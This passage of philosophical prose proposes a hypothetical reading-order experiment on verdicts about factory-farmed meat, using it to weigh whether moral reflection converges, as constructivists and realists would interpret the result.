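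An experimenter can look for this kind of disagreement on a small scale by having half her participants read Rachels first and then the best defence of eating meat, while the other half read them in the opposite order. Both groups then read replies to both sides and give their verdicts a month later. If 55% of one group and 40% of the other condemn factory-farmed meat, then this much reflection, at least, doesn't lead everyone to the same verdict. A gap wouldn't be surprising, since the order of moral dilemmas affected philosophers' verdicts even when Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked them to reflect. If the groups agree, a constructivist has some reason to expect the same verdict from longer reflection, but a realist still has to ask whether both groups have made the same mistake.
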